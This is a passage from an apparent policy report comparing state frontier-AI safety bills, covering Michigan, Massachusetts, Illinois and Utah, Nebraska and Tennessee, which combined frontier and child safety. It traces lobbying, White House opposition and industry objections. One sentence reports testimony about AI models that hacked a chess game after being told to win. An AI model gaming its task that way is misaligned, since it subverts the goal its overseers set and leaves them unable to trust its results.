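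The Secure AI Project, one of the three groups behind SB 53, is the obvious candidate for the source of Michigan's HB 4668. Its policy analyst Andrew Doris testified for the bill before the House Judiciary Committee in the summer of 2025. Michigan's bill, SB 53 and the April Illinois text also use the same three-part definition of a foundation model, so the drafters probably shared some material. But a group can testify for a bill it did not write, and neither Doris nor Lightner has said on the record who supplied the text.

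### A chair who could not move her own bill

Doris told the committee that the largest companies already wrote safety protocols voluntarily but might cut corners as competition grew, according to Nichols, who covered the hearing for Michigan Advance. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment described models that had hacked a chess game after being told to win. Lightner spoke mainly about a companion bill, HB 4667, which would create mandatory prison terms for using AI to commit crimes. She gave the example of a scammer who clones a granddaughter's voice. She may have focused on the criminal bill because it interested her more, though sponsors often let experts explain technical bills like the frontier bill.

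Representative Kelly Breen, a Democrat, asked whether the state would come into conflict with the Trump administration, which opposed state AI rules. Doris replied that his group would support the same bill in Congress, but that Congress was slow.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, opposed both bills. In *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*, it predicted that they would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. HB 4668 defines large developers by their spending and does not mention location, so leaving Michigan would not take a company outside the definition. The worry would be reasonable if the rule applied only to companies based in Michigan.

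Lightner chaired the Judiciary Committee, which helped the bill get an early start. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis prepared for the committee, is dated one day before she introduced the bill. In September the committee sent the bill on, but the Michigan Legislature's *Journal of the House* (2025) shows that the committee recommended only that the Committee on Communications and Technology take it up. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) lists this step as "reported without amendment", which makes it look more like an endorsement than it was. A week later the House moved the bill again, to the Regulatory Reform Committee.

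As of June 2026, LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2025) still listed that move as the last action. The bill's duties were supposed to begin on January 1, 2026, but it had not passed by then. The two-year session ends with 2026, and bills that have not passed by then die. Bloomberg Government had expected gridlock despite support from both parties, but disagreement between the two chambers cannot explain why this bill stalled, because it never left the House, where Lightner's party has the majority.

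### Massachusetts follows California twice

In Massachusetts, the sponsor's initiative is easier to trace. A year before SB 1047 existed, Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, filed *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023), which would have regulated generative AI models such as ChatGPT.

Finegold tried again in January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. S. 37, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), takes most of its AI provisions from the vetoed bill. It has the same thresholds for covered models, full shutdown requirement, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and ban on unreasonably risky releases. An outside "investigator" would check compliance every year. Finegold's summary on the legislature's website also lists a duty for operators of large computing clusters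 to identify customers who train models on them.

S. 37 was partly a copy, but Finegold also put a state fund for AI companies and research ahead of the safety rules and tied the bill's dollar thresholds to Boston-area inflation. The fund's text relies on revenue estimates certified by the secretary of elder affairs, which suggests that its drafters also borrowed from an unrelated Massachusetts law.

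In October 2025 the legislature's technology committee replaced the safety rules with rules from SB 53. The redraft, the Massachusetts Legislature's S. 2630 (2025), kept Finegold's title and fund. It repeats California's twelve definitions, ten framework topics, 15-day incident deadline and $1 million maximum penalty. Companies would report to the Attorney General instead of an emergency office, and a proposed public computing cluster is called MassCompute.

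The copying is easy to see in S. 2630, which calls its own parts "subdivisions", as California laws do, whereas S. 37 used "subsections". S. 2630 also mentions reports from "covered employees" without defining the term, which California defines in its Labor Code.

The redraft removed the yearly investigation, the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases and the duties on computing clusters. California had dropped largely the same provisions between SB 1047 and SB 53. The committee could have lost them all by copying SB 53 instead of SB 1047, which would explain the cuts without a lobbyist having asked for each one.

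Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) announced the result. Moore, who reported the redraft for the committee, described the bill's primary objective as creating a permanent board for MassCompute. The safety rules were evidently easier to advance as part of an economic growth plan, and Finegold's allies used the same approach the next year.

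In *Testimony re bills related artificial intelligence algorithms*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that any AI transparency rules from Massachusetts would almost certainly require different measurements and reporting from other states' rules. That objection is weak against S. 2630, which was as close to California's law as a state could reasonably get. It applies better to what the Senate did in 2026.

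### Independent evaluation in a bond bill

S. 2630 did not become law. In July 2026 its supporters tried to attach its frontier AI chapter to a bond bill that would let the state borrow money for economic development. Governor Maura Healey had proposed the bond bill without any AI safeguards.

Representative Cusack offered the chapter in the Massachusetts House as *Amendment #166 to H5562*. The House passed its $561 million bill without the chapter, by 148 votes to 2 (Katzen, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*, 2026). The Senate's version included a frontier AI chapter. Senators approved that version just after midnight on July 24 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026).

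The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered on July 23, has the strictest requirements. It adds three duties for large frontier developers.

The first is a public risk report, which the company must update at least every 180 days. It covers released models and any internal model materially more capable than those. The company must explain how a model could cause a catastrophe, what it has done to prevent this, and how much risk remains. The report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

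The second is a yearly third-party audit of whether the company has complied with the chapter's other transparency rules, including its own framework. Illinois had just enacted a similar requirement.

The third, independent evaluation, goes further than any enacted state law. At least every 120 days, and after each risk report, an outside evaluator must assess each type of catastrophic risk from the company's models. The evaluator must also assess how far the models can automate AI research and say whether it disagrees with the company's risk report. It gets access to unredacted documents and the company's most capable models, though the company may require it to work on the premises. The evaluator publishes its own report and may redact it only on the grounds the chapter allows. It could report that a model is dangerous even if an auditor finds that the company perfectly followed an inadequate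 framework.

The state could not use the findings to halt development, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. An unfavorable evaluation would therefore affect the company mainly through publicity, and perhaps by giving evidence to the Attorney General or to people suing it.

The amendment has some practical problems. Evaluations would start on January 1, 2027 for companies already large enough, but the Attorney General would have a year from the law's effective date to publish standards for evaluators. The first risk reports would not be due for 180 days, so the earliest evaluators might have no report to review. Evaluators must have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, yet the developer may pay them at market rates if the state has not arranged other funding. The amendment forbids payment that depends on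 the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again in four months still has a reason to be lenient.

### Anthropic and OpenAI take opposite sides

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. Tokmakov (2026) reported in *The State AI Law War* that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local policy, had told Politico that the company no longer thought transparency and self-reporting were sufficient. Tokmakov was writing on July 19, so Anthropic had backed independent evaluation in the bond bill before the Senate voted, but this does not show who wrote the language.

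OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to match Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks legislators feared.

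The warning about delay is the weaker argument. Rush's amendment schedules evaluations by the calendar and after risk reports, and does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. A company might still delay a model to avoid releasing it shortly before a critical report, or because its safety staff were busy with evaluators, but OpenAI would have to show that these effects were large. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger because the Massachusetts duties would start a year before the Illinois audits and involve a different kind of work, so a company could not meet both with one report.

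Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google also opposed the proposal. It gives August 18 and 19 as the dates of OpenAI's letters to Finegold and the committee negotiating the final bill.

OpenAI took the position one would expect from industry, but Anthropic asked for more than any state required. In October, Finegold spoke at an Axios event on a stage that carried Anthropic's logo. He said that AI rules should be a federal priority but that states should step in, as Moberg (2026) reported in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. He had been filing AI bills for more than three years by then, so Anthropic cannot be the reason he took up the subject.

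### Still in conference in December

The House rejected the Senate's version, and on July 30 the two chambers named six negotiators, including Finegold. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that new rules let the legislature vote on negotiated bills after July 31, the former deadline. As of December 3, the negotiators had not reached an agreement, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House's lead negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. The bill dies if the chambers do not pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

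Something other than AI may be holding up the bond bill. The Senate also attached a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law, and the package covers many other subjects. Being part of a bond bill gives an AI provision a better chance of reaching the governor than it would have alone, but also exposes it to unrelated disputes. The negotiators could keep the chapter copied from California and drop the evaluations, or replace them with an Illinois-style audit, as OpenAI has asked.

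Finegold's persistence explains much of why Massachusetts has a proposal, but less about its wording, which changed when California's did and again when the Senate adopted the evaluation language. Lightner got her bill a hearing but not a floor vote, even as a committee chair in the majority party. Introducing a bill takes only one willing legislator, so the number of states with frontier AI bills is a poor guide to how many are close to having a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which includes both states' bills in its comparison, describes measures such as published safety frameworks as "an emerging global baseline." The bills are weaker evidence of that baseline than laws would be, because they show only that legislators are converging on what to propose.

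Yet legislators can still copy bills that fail. After its veto, SB 1047 became the basis of S. 37, and Didech's stalled bill reappeared in Michigan within months. For an advocate, a failed bill may be a better source than an enacted one, because nobody has negotiated the audits out of it. Legislators in other states will be able to use the Massachusetts evaluation language in 2027, whatever the negotiators decide.

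## Frontier safety joined to child safety in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee

In January 2026, Republican legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee introduced bills that combined most of SB 53 with a requirement it lacks, a published child protection plan for limiting the harm that chatbots do to minors. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* counted Illinois as a fourth state where legislators merged the two subjects that year. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups behind SB 53, lobbied for the bills in all three Republican states, while White House officials pressed legislators to drop or narrow them. None of the bills became law, and in each state, rules for chatbots got further than rules for frontier models.

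### How Nebraska's bill combined the two

The clearest example is Nebraska's LB 1083, which Senator Tanya Storer introduced on January 15. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan", Nebraska's version of the frontier AI framework. For frontier models, the plan covers the same ten topics as California's framework.

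LB 1083 also regulates large chatbot providers, which are companies that offer a covered chatbot in Nebraska and have, with their affiliates, at least $25 million in annual revenue. A covered chatbot lets ordinary people converse with a foundation model, is likely to attract minors and has at least one million monthly active users. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) puts the threshold at 10 million users in the United States. That appears to be a mistake, because the figure is one million in both the bill and *AI safety regulations considered*, the Legislature's news report on the hearing.

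A company can be a chatbot provider without having trained a model. A company that builds a companion app on another developer's model has no duties under SB 53, but it would have them under LB 1083 if it had enough users and revenue. OpenAI, which trains frontier models and runs a popular chatbot, would fall into both categories.

The bill defines a child safety risk as a foreseeable risk that a chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. This comparison with human conduct spared the drafters from listing forbidden topics, but a court would have to decide what recklessness means when no person wrote the message.

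In its plan, a chatbot provider explains how it assesses these risks, what it does to reduce them and how it uses outside experts. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it puts a new model into the chatbot. As in SB 53, the company sets its own standard, and the state can fine it for failing to meet it.

Under LB 1083, if a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to self-harm and the child was hurt, the provider would have 15 days after discovering the incident to tell the Attorney General. Frontier developers would have California's deadlines for critical safety incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours to alert an authority in an emergency. The 24-hour rule does not apply to child safety incidents, so a company would have 15 days to report even if it found that the child was still in danger. This is odd because the bill's supporters talked mainly about teenage suicide.

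The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer and up to $50,000 from a large chatbot provider. Each maximum is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which the company's duties begin. It is unclear from the text which maximum applies when a company in both categories breaks the child safety rules.

LB 1083 is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers would have to report any theft or accidental release of model weights, and any loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. The Attorney General could update the bill's thresholds by regulation. Whistleblower protection would cover any employee of the regulated companies, whereas California protects only those who work on the relevant risks.

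One clause of the bill refers to employees' reports under section 6, but the whistleblower rules are in section 7, which suggests that someone renumbered an earlier draft. The bill also creates a fund for juvenile mental health but gives it no source of income. The fines go to schools instead, as the state constitution requires.

Utah's HB 286 and Tennessee's HB 1898 (SB 2171 in the Senate) use variations of the design. The table covers the first substitute of the Utah bill, from the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), and the original Tennessee bill, as summarized in BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026).

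| | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee HB 1898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must plan for child safety | Large frontier developers that run a chatbot with 1 million monthly users | Any company with $25 million in revenue and such a chatbot | Any company with $25 million in revenue and such a chatbot |
| Documents | Two separate plans | One combined plan | Two separate plans |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Attorney General | Attorney General |
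| Maximum fine for frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | Higher than for chatbot providers |
| Furthest point reached | House floor | Out of committee, with a new text | Passed the House after narrowing |

Utah's drafters seem to have used New York's law as well as California's. Utah's rising fines are the same as New York's, and as in New York, a developer needs the state office's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months. New York legislators had introduced that text on January 6, so Utah's drafters could have copied it.

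### The campaign by Encode and the Secure AI Project

The Utah and Nebraska bills share wording that did not come from SB 53. In both, the first kind of critical safety incident includes the "inadvertent release of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. Both also define a covered chatbot in nearly identical words. The sponsors introduced the bills within weeks of each other. A common draft is a more likely explanation than one sponsor copying the other, because the same two groups were lobbying for both bills.

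The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to trace the campaign. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January, shortly before Storer introduced LB 1083. By mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting staff time. In Tennessee, they again registered lobbyists, apparently from a single firm, before the sponsors introduced the bill. They also ran a group there called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

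The Utah effort began earlier. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who had testified for Michigan's bill, registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. His group also hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House. On January 14, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, who was running for the state senate and introduced HB 286 days later.

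Both articles emphasize the groups' liberal donors and staff, which matter more to how Republicans saw the campaign than to what the bills would do. The donation is the most awkward fact for the groups, but it is poor evidence that the money secured the bill. Doris had registered three months before Encode donated, so the groups were probably already working on Utah legislation by then. Fiefia also had his own reasons to take up the subject, having worked at Google and co-chaired a national task force on state AI policy, according to TechBuzz News (2026). He did not respond to the Examiner.

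The Secure AI Project told the Examiner that elected officials approach it, and that public support for AI rules probably explained much of this "inbound interest". Encode's Adam Billen said it had worked with policymakers and others in Utah to "help craft smart policy". TechBuzz News wrote that the Secure AI Project had helped shape HB 286. These accounts are compatible, since a legislator can approach a group first and then receive a draft. The lobbying dates show that the groups were at work in each state before the bill appeared, but not who made the first approach, because a group might register after a legislator asks for help.

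The polls also came from the campaign. Encode and the Secure AI Project commissioned one in Utah, which found that 90 percent of voters supported requiring AI developers to have safety and security protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* published the poll with the bill's launch. In Tennessee, Anchor Research polled 503 likely voters on legislation described in the same words, and 88 percent supported it, according to UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* (2026).

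The question joined the two subjects, so we can't tell from the answers how many voters wanted rules on catastrophic risk. It also mentioned no costs or objections. In a separate poll, the Sutherland Institute (2026), a Utah think tank, found that voters broadly supported AI regulation but put parents, tech companies and schools ahead of government in keeping children safe. Voters can hold both views, but a legislator who saw only the first poll would have overestimated demand for a state law.

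The bill was already in trouble when Encode used the Utah results in a mass-texting campaign that blamed opposition to it on "an unelected White House bureaucrat".

### Utah: a one-sentence memo

A House committee approved HB 286 on January 27 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent, according to a report by the committee's chair, Hawkins (2026). But in early February, White House officials repeatedly urged Fiefia to abandon the bill, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

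The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated February 12, is a single sentence that calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal or policy argument. Axios reported that the office addressed the document to state senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore, although the bill was still in the House.

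The child safety provisions did not protect the bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had excluded child safety from its proposal for Congress to override state AI rules. But Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) explains that the order did not exempt every bill with a child safety rationale, and that the administration could still oppose those it considered onerous.

Matching California's SB 53 did not protect HB 286 either. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a Model Republic newsletter article that defends HB 286, says White House AI adviser David Sacks had praised Hochul for bringing the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Copying SB 53 weakened the likely outcome in New York, where the legislature had already passed a stricter bill, but would have added a law in Utah, which had no such law. This difference explains what the article presents as a contradiction.

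Fiefia defended the bill on the House floor by telling the story of Adam, a teenager who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means to put it on hold, and the House never took a final vote (UPR, *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, 2026). By March 6 the House had filed it among the bills that did not pass (BillTrack50, 2026).

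The White House very probably stopped HB 286. The bill had no recorded opposition in its committee vote, and House Speaker Mike Schultz linked its failure to the administration's objections. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) quotes him saying he could understand concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". That describes the bill poorly, since it gives the federal government no instructions and excludes the government's lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk. The concern may still have been a convenient reason for a Republican leader who did not want a fight with a Republican president.

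Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, kept arguing that states should regulate AI. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, wrote to state leaders that HB 286 was "the bare minimum". Fifty Republican state lawmakers from around the country complained to Trump about pressure on legislators in Utah and elsewhere, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Supporters in Utah bought billboards attacking Sacks.

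None of this revived HB 286. But Fiefia had a second bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which would require chatbots that simulate relationships to remind minors every hour that they are not human, and would ban content promoting suicide or self-harm to minors. It is more prescriptive than HB 286 because it sets rules for companies' products, while HB 286 would only require a plan. Yet it cleared the House while HB 286 was on hold, and Schultz said the House would "for sure" move it forward. This suggests that the objection was to regulating frontier developers rather than to child safety rules as such.

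### Nebraska: the committee picks another bill

No one testified against LB 1083 at its hearing on February 9. Doris, the Attorney General's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference testified for it. Storer called the bill a "light approach" and said it complied with Trump's executive order, which let states protect minors. She later made it her priority bill.

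In March the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee advanced LB 1083 by 7 votes to 0, with one member absent. It first replaced the bill's entire text with language from Senator Dave Murman's LB 939, the Saving Human Connection Act. The new text would require companies whose chatbots have human-like features to put users' psychological well-being and privacy ahead of profit, and would bar minors from those features. Users and the parents of minors could sue for $100 to $10,000 per incident. The amended bill contained nothing about catastrophic risk, model weights or frontier developers.

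Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials had pressed lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee for changes. It is not clear that this pressure led the Nebraska committee to replace the original text of LB 1083, and Storer did not comment to Axios. The replacement was harder on chatbot companies than the original and let users sue them, which LB 1083 had not. The White House had just advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in child safety law, so the committee evidently did not follow its wishes in full.

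The replacement, a chatbot measure, did not save Storer's bill. The legislature killed LB 1083 on April 17 by indefinitely postponing it, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

A third proposal, which the committee considered at the same February hearing, did better. Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user could reasonably think otherwise. For minors, it would add recurring reminders, limits on rewards that encourage more use, and measures against sexual content and emotional dependence. Chatbots would also need a way to direct users who mention suicide to crisis services.

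Only the Attorney General could enforce LB 1185. Tech Nebraska, an industry association, supported it partly because it created no private right to sue and did not make developers automatically liable for how others use their products. The proposal became law through another bill, LB 525, and takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to a list from WashU Law. The list also includes an Idaho law with nearly the same title and the same effective date, which suggests that the lighter chatbot bill was also spreading between states, competing with the version that included frontier safety.

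### Tennessee: narrowed, passed and abandoned

Senator Ken Yager and Representative Jason Zachary, the deputy speaker, sponsored the Tennessee bill. Their press release, as reproduced by UCBJ, opened with children and families, cited lawsuits over teenage deaths, and mentioned hackers and biological weapons only at the end. In March, three House panels approved the bill without a dissenting vote.

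On April 7, Yager told the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee that "this bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House", after a phone call that morning. He said it no longer regulated companies simply for being frontier developers and now covered "only chatbots". Unlike Fiefia, Yager was offered changes, and he accepted them. Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the hearing, records a 6-to-3 vote for the amended bill. According to the summary, the amendment kept published child safety plans, 15-day incident reports and fines of up to $50,000.

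Reports conflict on the bill's final scope. A week later, Doris told a state advisory council that the Senate text included the White House's feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). But StateScoop described the bill as still requiring frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks. It also presented the revenue and user thresholds as results of the narrowing, although the original bill already had them. StateScoop probably mixed up versions of the bill, and Yager, who carried the amendment, is the better authority on what it did.

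The House seems to have passed the chatbot-only text as well. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the House's last amendment under drafting number 17065, the same number BillTrack50 lists for a Senate amendment filed on April 10. The House adopted its amendment on April 16 and then passed the bill 94 to 0 (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026). The unanimous vote is therefore evidence of support for a child protection plan, but probably not of members' views on frontier safety.

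The vote also had little at stake, because the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before. The House bill reached the Senate on April 20, and the legislature adjourned for the year three days later, according to Kerry Roberts' *April 24, 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). Neither version passed, according to a research plan from the State of Tennessee (2026). SB 1493 would have made it a felony to train AI in ways that might cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide, but the legislature enacted it as a request for a study, according to the same plan.

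Yager had already made the change the White House suggested, so White House opposition cannot fully explain why senators sent the Tennessee bill back. Industry groups still opposed the bill, and the session was nearly over. No senator's public explanation has emerged, so how much each factor mattered is unknown.

### What CCIA and NetChoice objected to

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2026) opposed Nebraska's bill in a letter of March 18, six days before the committee filed its replacement. It argued that frontier safety and child safety need "fundamentally different regulatory approaches" and did not belong in a single plan. The argument has some merit, because companies can study harmful conversations in large numbers and adjust a chatbot after release, but may have no chance to correct a mistake that causes a catastrophe. However, LB 1083 listed separate topics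 for the two risks and let companies decide how to handle each, so covering both in one document would have done little practical harm. The objection did not apply to Utah and Tennessee, which required separate plans.

CCIA also complained that LB 1083 covered customer service chats, educational platforms and workplace tools. The user and revenue thresholds would exclude most of these, but a large retailer's support chatbot could meet them all. StateScoop reported that the Tennessee bill exempted customer service and video game chatbots, so Nebraska legislators could fix the problem with a similar exemption and keep the bill. CCIA's warning about frivolous lawsuits was weaker, because LB 1083 let employees sue over retaliation but gave users no new right to sue.

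CCIA (2026) called the "catastrophic risk" language in Tennessee's bill outdated and said that California and New York had moved away from similar wording. But both states' laws use that term and share a definition of it. CCIA also pointed out an unusual clause that would void the law once Congress enacted a federal AI framework, but said it offered little comfort because companies would have to comply in the meantime. That is true, but a trade group worried about a lasting patchwork of state rules had more reason to welcome the clause than to list it among its objections.

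NetChoice's main legal argument was about free speech. In *Letter of Opposition*, Bos (2026) told the Tennessee Senate Judiciary Committee that safety plans force companies to express opinions. She argued that under *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision, courts scrutinize required disclosures more closely when they go beyond plain facts. A company's account of how it "defines and assesses thresholds" for catastrophic risk involves judgment. The argument would apply equally to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, from which those words come, and to similar laws.

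Bos also predicted that parents suing a chatbot company would use its child safety plan as evidence of what the company knew and had promised to prevent. This is NetChoice's most persuasive point, because it is probably correct. Nebraska's bill expressly preserved existing rights to sue, so it would have allowed the same use. Supporters could reasonably call that a benefit, but it would give companies another reason to write vague plans, which is already a weakness of SB 53's approach.

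NetChoice (2026) was less careful when it later testified to the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee that a Nashville health startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in seed funding would have to hire outside auditors and assess catastrophic risks. A company of that size would fall far below the bill's revenue thresholds, and the bill called for companies to describe their use of outside experts but did not require an audit. The next day, the committee adopted Yager's amendment, which removed the frontier duties but left the chatbot duties that NetChoice also opposed.

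### What the child safety framing gained and cost

The child safety framing attracted supporters who might not have backed a bill about rogue models and biological weapons. Catholic and family groups testified in Nebraska, and bereaved parents campaigned in Utah. The framing also let Republican sponsors present AI regulation as a conservative cause and argue that their bills fell within the executive order's exception for child safety. Michigan's frontier bill also had a Republican sponsor, but the supporting testimony Nichols reported came from AI policy groups.

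Adding child safety also made the frontier safety provisions easier to remove. Once a sponsor had presented a bill mainly as protection for children, colleagues could drop those provisions and still say they had acted on the problem. That happened in Tennessee, and Nebraska's committee went further by substituting a chatbot bill already before the legislature. The Nebraska and Tennessee bills also regulated more companies than SB 53 does, because they covered chatbot providers that had never trained a frontier model, and this gave more of the industry a reason to object.

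The public argument also became less clear. In Mintz's summary of a radio interview, Fiefia talks about the "catastrophic risks" that chatbots may pose to children. In both HB 286 and SB 53, that term refers to mass casualties or enormous property damage from a single incident. A legislator who followed the debate through such statements would have heard little about model weights or internal use, and would have had little reason to defend the provisions on them when someone proposed cutting them.

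A bill limited to frontier safety might have done no better in these states. According to Bos, the White House's March recommendations said that states should not regulate AI development at all, and such a bill would have been a clearer target. The child safety provisions probably helped the frontier provisions get hearings and early votes that they would have struggled to win alone, but did not get them enacted.

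Utah's version would have been the hardest to split into separate frontier safety and child safety bills, because only companies that trained frontier models had to write child protection plans. Removing those companies would have left nobody to regulate. That may be one reason the White House called the bill unfixable, though its memo gave no reasons.

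## Illinois and the first audit requirement

Illinois legislators also proposed combining frontier safety with child safety in early 2026, but the bill that became law left child safety out. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill (SB) 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law. Most of the text comes from California's SB 53, with some additions from New York's law. SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although they had backed rival bills in April.

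### Three competing bills

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced the simplest of the early bills, SB 3312, on February 3, with HB 4799 as its House counterpart. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), is essentially SB 53 with Illinois agencies in place of California's, and does not require audits. It proposes a public computing cluster, ILCompute, much like MassCompute in the Massachusetts bill. The drafters forgot to change the state in the federal-equivalence clause, which lets a federal rule qualify even if it does not require companies to report incidents "to the State of California".

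SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was much stricter. It would have required yearly audits and prohibited large frontier developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York was dropping a similar ban at the time. The Illinois bill has the same design as Nebraska's LB 1083, with a combined safety and child protection plan and the same thresholds for chatbot providers. Its list of critical safety incidents uses the same wording on model weights as the Utah and Nebraska bills. Representative Daniel Didech, whose stalled 2025 bill had reappeared in Michigan, introduced HB 4705, a House bill with the same title.

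The child safety rules in SB 3261 had a gap. Like Nebraska's bill, SB 3261 would have required plans even from chatbot companies that had not trained a frontier model. But it defined a child safety risk as one from a frontier developer's own model, in a chatbot that developer runs. A company whose companion app used someone else's model would therefore have had to plan for a risk that its app could not pose under this definition. The definition would make more sense in a bill like Utah's, which covered only frontier developers' chatbots, so the drafters may have merged two versions.

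The third bill, SB 3444, was mainly a limit on lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced it on February 4. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To get this protection, the developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report.

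SB 3444 defines critical harm in nearly the same way as the original RAISE Act. New York's legislature had used the definition to prohibit certain releases, whereas the Illinois bill used it to exempt companies from paying for certain harms. Because the protection began at 100 casualties, a merely careless developer would have faced less legal risk if its model caused 100 deaths than if it caused 99.

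The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer could skip the documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill also treated compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework as compliance with its own. A company already following SB 53 could therefore have argued that it qualified for the protection without doing anything new.

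*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was slightly exaggerated, since the bill did not protect reckless developers or cover smaller disasters. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that people who engage in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. By that standard, the bill required very little of AI companies. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible".

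Anthropic backed SB 3261 instead. Munis wrote that it would hold developers liable if a model harmed a child, but the bill's text would only have let the Attorney General seek fines from developers that broke its rules on plans, reports and other duties. It would not have given the child's family a new way to sue.

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a shift from resisting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one. But in May OpenAI testified for SB 315, which lacks SB 3444's protection from lawsuits.

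### Two weeks in May

SB 315 had existed since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text. Reusing an old bill saved time, which mattered because the session was due to end on May 31. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four Senate floor amendments in all.

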